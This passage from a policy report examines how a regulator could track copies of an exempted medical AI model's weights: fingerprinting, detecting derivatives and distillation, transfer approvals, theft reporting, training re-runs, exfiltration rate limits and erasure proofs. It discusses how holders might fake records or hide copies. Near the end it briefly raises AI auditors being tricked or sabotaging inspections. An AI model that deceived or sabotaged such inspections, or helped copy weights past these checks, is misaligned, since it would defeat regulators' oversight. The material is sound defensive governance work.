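Unlike a company investigating a theft, the agency can set conditions before the model exists. It could require the holder to plant a fingerprint during training, such as an odd response to a secret prompt. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints survived compression and most survived further training on general instructions and on medical conversations. Anyone who knew the prompt could try to remove the fingerprint, so the agency should keep custody of the prompt and share it with as few of the holder's staff as possible.

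### When most alarms are false

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, most of the models that test positive can be false alarms if few of the models screened are derivatives. Suppose the agency screens 1,000 models, five of which are derivatives of the medical model, with a test that also detects 95% of derivatives. On average, it will correctly flag 4.75 of the five and wrongly flag about ten of the other 995. Only about a third of the nearly 15 models that test positive will be derivatives.

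False alarms make up a larger share of positive results as the search widens. Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 29,000 of them wrongly. More than 60% of the models there have no stated parent, so the agency could not clear many of the flagged models by reading their descriptions. Nikolić and colleagues report that 90% to 95% of their positive results were correct, but that share would be lower in a search of Hugging Face. About 70% of the models in their larger set were derivatives, and false alarms make up a smaller share of positive results when true cases are common.

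A second test helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Applied to the 15 positive models, another test with the same error rates would keep, on average, about 4.5 of the true derivatives and 0.1 false alarms. But two tests based on answers might well make the same mistake, since a rival medical model that resembles the original in one would probably resemble it in the other. Comparing weights would be a better second step. The agency could also start with fewer suspects. If an employee's tip put the probability that a particular model was stolen at 50%, a positive result would raise it to about 99%.

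A false accusation could ruin a small company, and Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should use their scores as the sole basis for enforcement. A dispute over a Huawei model shows how hard it is to interpret a score without a baseline. In July 2025 an anonymous group calculated a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the figure for days before anyone compared it with the range for unrelated models, which was roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The group's analysis then went offline, and no neutral party could repeat it. An agency with a reference copy and a published method could at least repeat such an analysis properly.

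### Distillation through public access

A customer who bought a million answers of 1,000 tokens each from the medical model would have a training set of a billion tokens. By spreading the questions over 1,000 accounts, the customer would ask only 1,000 from each, about as many as a busy clinic might ask in a few weeks. Training an existing open model with seven billion weights on those answers would take around 4×10^19 FLOP, far below any threshold.

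The holder can declare the models it distils itself, but not derivatives it doesn't know about. It can also watch for customers whose questions look like a systematic survey of the model's knowledge. The agency could require the holder to report suspected distillation promptly, much as states must report a suspected loss of nuclear material. It could also limit how many answers one customer may buy, or forbid access to the model's most dangerous subjects. These measures would slow down a determined buyer, who could still distil the model eventually.

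Proving distillation afterwards is hard. The models in the study by Zhang and colleagues included distilled ones, but only as part of a mixture, so the 87.8% detection rate is little evidence of how well distillation alone can be detected. Researchers have begun to build larger test sets. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses 64 distilled models, made from every combination of four teachers, four students and four sets of training material. Even a reliable test would not rule out innocent explanations. Text written by popular models is all over the internet, and a developer's model could pick up some of the medical model's habits by training on web pages that quote it.

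For now, the public mostly has to take a developer's word. Microsoft AI (2026) states that it trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch and "without distillation from third-party models". An outsider with access only to the finished model can't confirm that. An inspector with the training data could check much of it, and the MIRI draft would give inspectors that data for any run above 10^22 FLOP. The seven-billion-weight student in the example would use less than a hundredth of that much compute, so its developer would not have to show the data to anyone.

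## Reporting transfers, outside hosting and public release

A hospital that buys a copy of the medical model receives its weights and can then run the model, alter it or pass it on without the holder's help, whereas a customer who distils the model never receives the weights. The agency's rules on handovers should therefore depend mainly on who ends up with usable weights and whether anyone could later reverse the handover.

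### Which events need a report

An agency can ask the holder either to give notice and then go ahead, or to wait for approval. Notice is quicker and suits steps that the agency could reverse. Nobody can reliably recall a copied file, so most transfers of weights need approval. The time limits below are suggestions.

| Event | Who reports | When | Notice or approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the weights | Seller and buyer | 60 days before, and within a day of delivery | Approval |
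| Loan for testing | Holder and laboratory | 14 days before, and when the laboratory deletes its copy | Approval of the laboratory once, then notice of each loan |
| Hosting by a cloud company | Holder and cloud company | 30 days before the first copy arrives | Approval of the company and each building, then notice of new copies |
| Access through an interface | Holder | Every three months; suspected distillation at once | Neither for individual customers |
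| Merger or sale of the holder | Both companies | 60 days before the deal closes | Approval |
| Bankruptcy of the holder | Holder, then the court's administrator | On the day of filing | Notice of the filing, approval of any sale of the weights |
| Theft or loss | Whoever kept the copy | Within 24 hours of suspecting it | Notice |
| Public release | Holder | Six months before | Approval |

Loans should be rare, since testers can usually work on the holder's isolated server. A loan makes sense when the testers have reason to distrust the holder's machines.

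A cloud company that hosts the model should file its own report, because it knows better than the holder where its systems keep duplicates.

Selling access to a model over the internet does not transfer its weights. A quarterly summary of customers by country and volume should therefore be enough, since approving each of several thousand clinics would mostly produce paperwork.

A merger can change who controls a model without moving its files. If a foreign state-owned company bought the holder, a different government could gain control of the model while every address in the custody declaration remained correct. The agency would need to decide before the deal closed, while it could still require the seller to delete the weights or place them with another keeper.

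Bankruptcy is harder to handle, because the weights may be the company's most valuable asset and creditors will want the administrator to sell them to the highest bidder. An unpaid cloud company might also erase its disks, or reuse them without erasing them properly. The exemption should forbid any sale without the agency's approval, and national law would have to include the same ban, or a bankruptcy court might ignore it. The agency could also take a deposit from the holder at the start, to pay for guarded storage if the company failed.

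### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has come closest to licensing transfers of weights. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. As Perkins Coie explains, the rule required a licence to send closed weights trained with more than 10^26 operations to any country. The requirement also covered later transfers between foreign countries or within one.

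The rule also covered foreign developers. If a German company trained a large enough model on controlled American chips, the weights fell under American export law. They remained under it even after being fine-tuned or compressed, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). An agency would want the same principle for exempted models, so that a buyer could not escape its duties by spending $60 to fine-tune the model.

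Companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could receive weights without a licence. They could store them in a third country, unless it was China, Russia or another place on a restricted list. The storage site had to meet security standards, and an independent assessor would certify this every year. Server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. For companies headquartered anywhere else, BIS would refuse a licence by default.

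This exception was weaker on reporting. A company that received chips under it had to sign a certificate promising not to pass them on without permission, but no such certificate was required for weights. The exception also did not require anyone to tell BIS that weights had been transferred. American officials could therefore have known the location of every large shipment of chips to Germany without having any record of a model sent there.

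The rule did not control open weights. On its face, a company needed permission to send its weights to one customer in Brazil but not to publish them for anyone to download. BIS also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model, a threshold that would have risen as open models improved. This makes some sense, since restricting a model does little good when anyone can download an equally capable one.

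Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule remained legally in effect until Commerce completed a formal rulemaking, although many people had taken the announcement as a repeal. Commerce completed that rulemaking on 19 November 2026 with a new rule that removed most of the old one, including its entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

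The licensing system therefore remained in the regulations for 22 months without anyone enforcing it, and there is no record of how well it would have worked. It would have affected few models at first. Perkins Coie put the threshold at roughly double the compute of the most advanced models of early 2025, and by Kaplan's figures most of the Claude models released in 2026 were still below it. The medical model would have been far below it.

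### What American law says about weights now

American law no longer has a licence requirement written specifically for weights, but export controls can still apply to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving a foreigner access to weights probably counts as releasing technology, which export law can control. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS has long treated offering software for download abroad as an export. An export needs a licence only if a rule or order requires one, and the government can issue such an order to a single company by letter.

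On 12 June 2026, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Officials had reportedly heard that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the models' hacking capabilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole order on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) records.

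The order treated answering a foreigner's question as an export of the model. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had said otherwise in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014. It also notes that a bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacked that power. Commerce could reply that a customer can distil a model from its answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough. Under export law, showing a program's machine-readable code to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

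An agency could avoid this argument by defining a transfer as handing over the weights, or control of a stored copy, and writing separate rules for interfaces. It should also avoid rules that a holder can obey only by cutting off every customer. If the agency wanted to exclude users in certain countries, the holder would need to verify its customers' identities before the service opened.

The November 2026 rule does restrict some remote access to chips. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. The threshold is roughly 760 H100s or the equivalent. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to close a way around its limits on shipping chips. A service running the medical model on 40 H100s would be far below the threshold, whoever its customers were.

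For now, an American holder could probably sell the medical model's weights to most foreign hospitals without asking permission, unless Commerce sent it a letter requiring it to or the buyer was subject to another restriction. The agency would therefore have to create its own procedure for such transfers.

### Sending the model to hospitals abroad

Suppose that in 2031 a consortium of twelve Kenyan hospitals wants a copy of the medical model. The agency should first ask why access over the internet would not be enough. The consortium might answer that its connections are unreliable and that it does not want to send patient records abroad. Those are good reasons, and the second applies to many hospitals.

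On 1 September the holder and the consortium file a joint application. It identifies the version by its hash, 9c4e, and gives the proposed building, keeper, security level and number of copies. The consortium asks for two copies, one to run and one as a backup. The holder has already deleted the copy it kept for outside testers and has three copies of the final weights left, so the approved total would rise to five. Inspectors visit the Kenyan site and check that it meets the same security level as the holder's site. The agency approves the transfer on 20 October.

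The holder copies the weights to an encrypted drive and sends the key separately. The courier has custody of the drive in transit. When it arrives, the consortium decrypts the weights and computes the hash itself, because a hash copied from the holder's paperwork would not show whether the weights received match those sent. Each side then reports to the agency without seeing the other's form.

| | Holder's report | Consortium's report |
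|---|---|---|
| Date | Sent 3 November 2031 | Received 5 November 2031 |
| Drive | Serial number K-2207 | Serial number K-2207 |
| Hash of the decrypted weights | 9c4e | 9c4e |
| Final weights kept after the transfer | Three copies | Two copies |
| What happened to the drive | Handed to the courier | Erased 6 November, with an inspector present |

These reports match. If the consortium had reported the hash 3fe8, it would have received the four-bit version, which the holder had promised to delete by June 2030. The agency would then know that the holder had sent the wrong file and had not deleted it as promised. A hash that matched nothing on record might mean only that the drive had damaged the file, but the consortium should not run the model until someone had found the cause.

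Comparing the two sides' reports can reveal a missing drive or a substituted file, but not an extra copy that both sides have agreed to hide or one that the consortium makes the following week. A courier could also copy the drive, but the copy would be useless without the key.

The consortium would take on the holder's duties. It would file its own custody declaration, report derivatives and thefts, accept inspections, and delete the model by the same date, 1 March 2040. It should owe these duties directly to the agency. If they existed only in the sales contract, the holder alone could enforce them, and it might not do so once it had been paid. Kenya would also have to belong to the agreement, or inspectors would have no right to enter the building. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly allows nerve agents to be transferred only to member states.

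The consortium could not pass the weights on, even to a thirteenth hospital that joined later. That hospital could use the model over the consortium's network, or the members could apply for another approved copy. This restriction on transfers should also cover fine-tuned versions, because a Kenyan radiology model made from the weights would contain nearly everything in the original.

If a copy later turned up on a criminal's server, the hash would not show whether it came from the holder or the consortium, since both had the same file. The holder could embed a different fingerprint in each recipient's copy before sending it. The consortium's version would then have its own hash and need its own entry as a derivative. Being able to trace a leak seems worth the extra entry, provided that nobody removes the fingerprint.

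### Publishing the weights

When a holder publishes its weights, it transfers them to everyone, including people in states outside the agreement. Counting copies is then no longer useful, because the holder cannot know how many other people have. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, warns that developers lose control once they publish. The custody declaration for the final weights would end with the date of release. The holder would still have to declare any unpublished checkpoints, because one from before safety training could be worth stealing even after the final model was public.

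The case for allowing release is stronger for an exempted model than for an ordinary one, because the training ban prevents outside researchers from training a similar model to study. Through an interface, they can ask the model questions, but they cannot examine its internal signals or repeat an experiment after the holder changes or withdraws the model. With the weights, hundreds of teams could check the holder's test results, which are the least trustworthy part of the final report. Some might find, for example, that the model misreads scans from a type of machine that the holder never tried.

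Exemptions also concentrate power. Normally a company that overcharges for a good model will attract competitors, but the ban would forbid them to train one. The holder would have a legal monopoly, and whoever controlled the holder could decide which countries' hospitals had the model. The June 2026 order illustrates the risk, since a letter from one government to one company cut off customers all over the world. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open weights would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on, and the same question would matter to a health ministry that depended on a foreign interface.

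However, nobody can take back a public release. The agency could approve one based on good test results and learn two years later that a new tool had made the model much better at planning virology experiments. It could then only warn people, whereas if the weights were in five declared places, it could order the keepers to restrict or delete them. Safeguards would not help much, since anyone could train them away cheaply, and one malicious user among many thousands of honest ones might be enough to cause a disaster.

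Public release would also weaken the ban by giving everyone a model of a size that nearly everyone is forbidden to train. Developers could build further models by training it further or by using its outputs as training data, and many of these models would be small enough to need no report. Each exempted model released would increase the capability available to the people the ban was meant to restrain.

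Much of the research benefit is available without publishing the weights. The agency could require the holder to admit outside researchers to a secure site where they could study the weights but not remove them. It could also regulate prices and approve extra copies for regional hospital groups, as in the Kenyan case. These measures would do less than publication to reduce the concentration of power, because the holder and the agency would still decide who got access. But the extra copies would be spread over several countries, so no single company or government could switch them all off.

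On balance, the weights should stay closed by default. The agency could make an exception for a model that is no better at any dangerous skill than models already public. This adapts the AI Diffusion Rule's test, but the agency should compare each dangerous skill separately, whereas BIS would have compared overall benchmark scores. The agency should also have testers fine-tune the model to be as harmful as they can make it, since some people who download it will do the same.

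An American holder might challenge the approval requirement in court. It is unclear whether weights are speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. To provide these, the agency would probably have to publish its criteria, decide by a deadline and offer a quick route to appeal. None of this would be much of a burden on the agency, and holders elsewhere would benefit too.

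### What a report of theft can still achieve

A thief with a fast connection could copy the medical model in two minutes, before anyone filed a report. A thief trying to avoid attention might go more slowly. At ten megabits a second, copying 140 gigabytes takes about 31 hours. If an alarm went off after six hours and the holder cut the connection, the thief would have about a fifth of the file and could try to get the rest from any identical copy, so the Kenyan consortium would need a warning that day.

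The holder should report a suspected loss or theft without waiting for proof. A short first report could state which version is missing, whether it was encrypted, who had the key, and which other copies an intruder might reach. If a courier loses an encrypted drive but the key is safe, the holder can destroy the key, and the lost copy will probably never be readable. The agency should assume that someone has a working model if an intruder took the key as well.

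After a theft, the agency could use the final report to judge what the thief had gained. If the stolen model was strong in virology, the agency could ask DNA synthesis companies to screen orders more carefully. If it was strong at hacking, the holder could use its own copy to search important software for flaws, so that the software's makers could fix them before the thief found them. The agency should also have the reference copy retested with the newest tools.

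A report would also help investigators recognise the stolen model. Cloud companies and sites that host models could search for the file's hash, although this would find only unaltered copies. A confirmed theft would make tests based on a suspect chatbot's answers more convincing, particularly if the chatbot were run by a new medical service with no training records.

Holders will be tempted to hide a theft, since it could bring lawsuits and lose them their next exemption. The agency could make the penalty for hiding a theft much heavier than the penalty for suffering one, and keep the first report confidential while the holder secures its other copies. Some leniency for holders who report is reasonable, but it should not be automatic, because a dishonest holder could secretly sell the weights and then report them stolen. Inspectors would need to examine the access logs and check for damaged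 or missing hardware before the holder could alter the evidence.

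## Checking declared copies, hidden copies and deletion

Inspectors investigating a theft or making a routine visit need to know whether the holder's custody declaration is true. They can confirm in an afternoon that a listed copy exists, but confirming that it came from the authorised training run could take weeks of computing. They cannot confirm that there are no unlisted copies, however much work they do. Even watching the holder erase a file does not prove that no copies remain, because somebody may have copied it the day before.

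### Matching a copy to its entry

Suppose inspectors visit the holder of the medical model in June 2031, when three copies of the final weights remain. They arrive at all three sites in the same hour, because a link of 25 gigabits a second can carry the weights between buildings in 45 seconds, and a holder that had lost a copy could otherwise replace it while the inspectors travelled between sites. At each site they check the drive's serial number, have the holder decrypt the weights, and compute the hash on a machine they brought. If the hash is 9c4e, the copy is identical to the declared one. The inspectors' machine has now read the whole file, so it should stay at the site.

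A stored file can match its entry while the servers that hospitals use run a different model, such as a fine-tuned version with weaker safeguards. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a protected area of the chip, which would help because the chip could hash the weights it had loaded and sign the result. But they noted in 2024 that Nvidia's version of this technology worked on only one H100 at a time, and the medical model needs two.

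Inspectors could instead repeat the model's original tests on the public service and compare the scores, although a dishonest holder might recognise the questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter check, in which the checker picks past questions at random from the service's logs and reruns them on the declared model. If a different model had written 1% of the answers, a random sample of 300 would probably expose it.

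The logs would contain patients' details, so hospitals might object to the holder keeping them. Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could store their own logs and hand over only the entries the checker asks for, or that the holder could delete logs after a few days if no discrepancy appears. They estimate that storing the logs would add only about 0.01% or less to the cost of running a model.

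### Re-running parts of the training

A matching hash shows that a copy is the file the holder declared in March 2030, but not that the file came from the training run the agency authorised. The holder could have used twice the permitted compute, or different data, and declared the resulting weights in the usual way.

The agency can check the holder's account of the training by repeating parts of it. During the run, the holder records the code, the settings, the random numbers, the training data and the order in which the model saw them. It also saves checkpoints and sends the agency a hash of each one, so that the holder cannot substitute a different checkpoint later. The agency picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint, trains it on the recorded data for that stretch, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. If they agree,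 the holder's account of that stretch is probably right, including the number of tokens.

The medical run saved a checkpoint every six hours, which divides pretraining into 148 stretches of 12,000 chip-hours each. Repeating one would cost about $24,000. If the holder had falsified a tenth of the stretches, the agency would have to repeat about 22 to have a 90% chance of including a falsified one. That would cost $528,000, or 15% of the cost of pretraining. Repeating them on a cluster of 256 H100s would take six weeks, about as long as the holder planned to keep most of its checkpoints. Each stretch takes 1.7×10^22 FLOP, so the check might need approval as a training run under the MIRI draft.

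Shorter stretches would be cheaper, and with hourly checkpoints, 22 of them would cost $88,000. But the holder would accumulate nearly 900 checkpoints, or 870 terabytes of material worth stealing. The agency could avoid this by drawing its sample at the end of each day, after receiving that day's hashes. The holder would keep the chosen pairs, at most 44 checkpoints over the whole run, and could delete most of the others immediately.

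The agency also needs a place to do the work where the holder's weights and training data won't leak and the holder can't interfere with the result. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster" that both sides secure. The agency supplies and guards the machines, while the holder controls what leaves the building, which may be only a pass or a fail. Checkpoints loaded onto the cluster are additional copies, so the custody declaration must list them until someone erases them.

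If rerunning a stretch of training gives the result in the record, the recorded steps do lead from one checkpoint to the next. The holder may still not have taken those steps, because a determined cheat might construct a plausible record afterwards. Baker and colleagues list further checks that would make this harder. The agency can supply the random numbers that set the model's starting weights and the order of the data. It can also check that each checkpoint has memorised the text it was just trained on better than older text, that the weights never jump abruptly, and that performance improves along the usual curve. Baker and colleagues do not know which combination of checks would be enough.

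Reinforcement learning is harder to check this way. The model generates its own data during training, so nobody can fix its order beforehand. Inspectors could still rerun parts of this stage, but they would have one less safeguard against a fabricated record.

### Why honest re-runs differ

Even if the holder has told the truth, the repeated stretch will usually produce a file with a different hash. Computers round the results of most arithmetic, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

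AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from one run to the next, which can slightly change the result. Small differences in one step affect the next, so two runs drift apart. Using a different type of chip, or dividing the work among 256 chips instead of 2,000, adds further variation.

One solution is to make the machines do everything in the same order. According to Baker and colleagues, Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure. Nvidia's chips tend to run faster when the order isn't fixed, so a holder using them would lose some speed. The problem is easier to solve for a finished model, because engineers can convert its weights to whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. If the holder also records its random numbers and how the servers grouped the questions, inspectors should be able to reproduce the answers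 exactly.

For training, the agency can instead measure the variation by repeating the same stretch several times. It accepts the holder's checkpoint if it falls within the range of the agency's own results. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which honest variation was small compared with the traces left by a false record. It is unclear how well this would hold for a large model over thousands of chip-hours. A range wide enough to allow for rounding might also hide a small deliberate change, which is another reason to keep the stretches short.

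### Why no inspection can rule out another copy

Inspectors can find only what is in the places they search. The medical model would fit on a memory card, which could be hidden in any country without changing anything at the declared sites. Satellite images and power records may reveal a hidden data centre, but they can't help find an unplugged drive. Even an inspector holding the right drive might not realise it contains the model, because a well-encrypted file looks like random data without the key.

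In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) examined ten ways to detect unauthorised training and data centres. They noted that inspections of AI developers have a weakness that inspections of hardware lack, because people can quickly change or hide software.

Searches can still reduce doubt about hidden copies, though often by very little. As an invented example, suppose the agency thinks there is a 10% chance that a hidden copy exists, and that a search of the declared sites would have a 5% chance of finding it. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability falls to about 9.5%. If they then interview staff, which would expose a hidden copy 40% of the time, and again find nothing, it falls further, to about 6%. In general, finding nothing lowers the probability much only if the method had a good chance of finding a copy, and the agency will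 seldom know that chance well.

The agency should have controls in place before the holder saves its first checkpoint. A copy made on the twentieth day of training could still exist ten years later, and controls that start when the run ends cannot rule that out.

Inside a guarded site, inspectors can learn more from an inventory of storage than from a search for particular files. The holder lists every device large enough to hold a tenth of the weights and accounts for its whole capacity. If the archive at Site B has room for 200 terabytes and the declaration covers 144, inspectors can ask about the other 56. The holder would have to decrypt or erase anything it could not explain. Such an inventory would be impractical across a whole company, where any laptop could hold the compressed model, so unlisted devices must never enter the rooms where the weights are.

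Someone also has to monitor what enters and leaves the data centre. Scher and Thiergart propose that both sides do this jointly, an arrangement they take from the START treaty, but they are concerned with stolen chips. Guards looking for weights would have to search people as well as vehicles, because a portable drive is easier to miss than a rack of servers.

### Limits on outgoing data

Someone could copy a model out over a network connection without a guard seeing it, but engineers can limit how fast data passes through the connection. The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. The medical model's 140 gigabytes are 1.12 trillion bits, which take about 45 seconds to send at 25 gigabits a second and about 13 days at one megabit a second.

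| Outgoing speed | Full weights, 140 GB | Four-bit version, 35 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 25 gigabits a second | 45 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 19 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 31 hours | 8 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 13 days | 3 days |
| 10 kilobits a second | 3.5 years | 11 months |

The service could work within a limit of one megabit a second on outgoing traffic, because it sends out only text. If each of the 20 copies in memory writes 1,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, together they produce 0.64 megabits a second. Incoming traffic needs no such limit, so hospitals could still send in long records.

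A leak that takes thirteen days gives the holder time to notice it, unlike one that takes 45 seconds. But a speed limit is not enough. The service's legitimate answers add up to 140 gigabytes every three weeks, so volume alone does not distinguish a stolen model from ordinary business. The holder also has to match outgoing data against its record of answers. If it could account for 99% of the traffic allowed by the limit, at most 10 kilobits a second would be unexplained, and leaking the full weights at that rate would take three and a half years.

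The equipment is fairly ordinary. Scher and Thiergart favour a related restriction, in which chips are connected in groups of about 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything outside it. They want to let a data centre run finished models but prevent its chips from joining a large training run. They think operators could impose such limits with minor changes to existing technology, as long as inspectors could visit and keep cameras on the cabling.

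These limits suit Site A, where the servers have one narrow job. Backups and approved transfers move the whole file, so the holder should send them on encrypted drives and keep the network slow. The limits would be harder on a research team that fine-tunes the model every day and moves large files between machines, so that team should work inside the restricted area.

### Keys that stay in the chips

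Encryption can make the number of copies matter less. If the holder encrypts the weights with a key that exists only inside certain chips, a stolen file is useless without one of those chips. The agency could then focus on counting the chips, which have serial numbers and take up physical space.

This requires that nobody ever had the weights in readable form outside the protected chips, including during training. It also requires chips that can keep the data inside them secret, and Baker and colleagues are doubtful that current ones can. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's relevant security technologies. The experts they interviewed also recommended a separate region of the chip devoted to security, which leading AI chips lack. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory. If the agency relied on the keys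 and somebody later extracted one, every encrypted copy the agency had disregarded would become a working model.

Scher and Thiergart also mention a more speculative idea, in which a small part of the model, perhaps one layer, would run only in a monitored data centre. Every other copy would have to send its work there to get an answer, so the agency would know about all use of the model. This would work only if the missing part were very hard to reproduce, which they list among the difficulties. It would also make the hospitals in Kenya depend on a distant server, though they wanted a copy partly because their connections were unreliable.

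A simpler policy is to keep the weights in the data centre where the holder trained them, so that the agency would have only one building to watch. The holder of the medical model used three sites and sent a copy to Kenya, so each of those places needs equally strong controls. The guards must also be able to stop the operator and the host government from taking a copy, since either might want one.

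### People who would know

Employees may know about a hidden copy that no instrument can detect. In March 2030 at most 32 people had access to the medical model's copies outside the sealed drives, few enough that the agency could interview all of them every year.

Baker and colleagues suggest that staff regularly visit an office that the checker controls. If every visit lasts the same amount of time, the employer cannot tell who reported something. Employees could also review the parts of a declaration that concern their own work. An engineer who reads that the archive contained 147 checkpoints may remember 160, even if she did not know that the difference mattered.

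Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests financial rewards for whistleblowers and asylum for them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also proposes periodic statements of compliance signed by at least five employees from different divisions, although he expects them to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. For the medical model, the heads of operations, safety, training and security could sign alongside the chief executive, which would give each of them a personal reason to ask awkward questions first.

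Such methods work best against secrets that many people share. Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. Hiding a training run of that size would require many people to keep quiet, whereas one person can copy a file. Interviews might well expose a company policy of keeping an undeclared backup, since administrators and managers would have to know about it, but interviews would be much less likely to expose an engineer who made a copy alone and told nobody.

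Automation could weaken this evidence further, because fewer employees will know what is in the holder's storage if AI agents manage it. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies might have to train such agents to report violations and refuse to help with them. AI auditors could also search storage logs for unexplained copies, and the agency could wipe their memory afterwards to protect the holder's secrets. The agency would first have to be confident that nobody could trick these auditors and that they were not sabotaging the inspection. Scher raises both concerns, among others, about using AI to review code.

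### Proving that a device is empty

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where the file is. The data remain until something overwrites them, so an inspector learns very little from an empty folder.

A proof of secure erasure provides better evidence. The checker sends the device enough random data to fill all its writable memory, then asks for the data back. A device that returns everything correctly has no room for anything else. The data must be random because a device could compress anything with a pattern and use the space it saved. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) requires that, at some point in the exchange, the device's memory be identical to the checker's data, which must be as large as all the device's writable memory.

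To show that it has erased a four-terabyte drive, the holder can fill it with random data, which takes about four and a half hours at 250 megabytes a second. The inspector can then save time by requesting randomly chosen pieces instead of the whole contents. If the drive still held the 140 gigabytes of weights, 3.5% of the random data would be missing, and an inspector who requested 200 pieces would detect this more than 99.9% of the time. The four-bit version would displace less than 1% of the data, but an inspector who requested 1,000 pieces would detect it even more reliably.

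The proof fails if another machine can store the random data and supply the answers. Most versions therefore assume that the device is cut off from outside help. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) designed three protocols and proved them secure even when the device has an outside accomplice, provided that communication with the accomplice is relatively slow. An inspector can simply remove a single drive from the server and connect it to a trusted machine.

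The checker also has to know how much memory the device really has. Solid-state drives keep some spare capacity that the computer cannot address directly. On a four-terabyte drive, 7% spare capacity would be 280 gigabytes, twice the size of the medical model. Shredding the drive is safer than relying on a proof of erasure, and new drives are cheap compared with the weights, so these proofs make more sense for equipment that is too expensive to destroy. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar test for the memory of a whole AI cluster, in which a monitoring device uploads data and checks that the cluster can return it. The 40 H100s at Site A have a total of 3.2 terabytes of memory, which a 25-gigabit link could fill in 17 minutes. The test would have to cover nearly all of that memory, because the medical model needs less than a twentieth of it.

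In cloud storage, the holder's files may share drives with those of other customers, so nobody can fill or shred the drives. The practical choice is to destroy the encryption key, though anyone with a spare copy of the key could still decrypt the files.

All these methods apply only to the devices that the holder presents. If an engineer copied a checkpoint on 13 April 2030, even a perfect erasure of the archive on 14 April would leave that copy intact. The agency can be most confident about a drive whose whole history it knows. The three checkpoints at Site C go under seal in March 2030 and are due for deletion in March 2032. Before the drives are destroyed, the inspectors should check the seal and then compare the hash of the contents with the declaration. Without the hash check, the destroyed drives might not be the ones that held the declared checkpoints.

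### How ready these methods are

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of many of these measures in late 2024. "High" means they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the measure needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. Their time estimates cover design and implementation, and assume a political effort comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

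| Measure | What it would help to check | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Hidden copies | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves a site | Hidden copies | High | Under 2 years |
| Keeping full records of training | Origin of the weights | High | Under 1 year |
| Repeating tests on the model in service | Which model is running | Medium | Under 1 year |
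| Hashing the running model in secure hardware | Which model is running | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Re-running parts of training | Origin of the weights | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Keeping weights in the data centre that trained them | Hidden copies | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A data centre both sides trust | Origin of the weights and test results | Medium | 1–6 years |

Other assessments broadly agree. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues noted that governments had already used whistleblowers to enforce other rules. Expertise in inspecting data centres also existed, they wrote, but inspectors would need to know what standards to apply, and reporting built into chips still needed research on the hardware and its software. Scher reached a similar conclusion in 2026 about restrictions on AI research, though not about copies of weights. He considers whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence gathering and signed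 statements straightforward to introduce, but thinks methods of checking what chips are doing need substantial research first.

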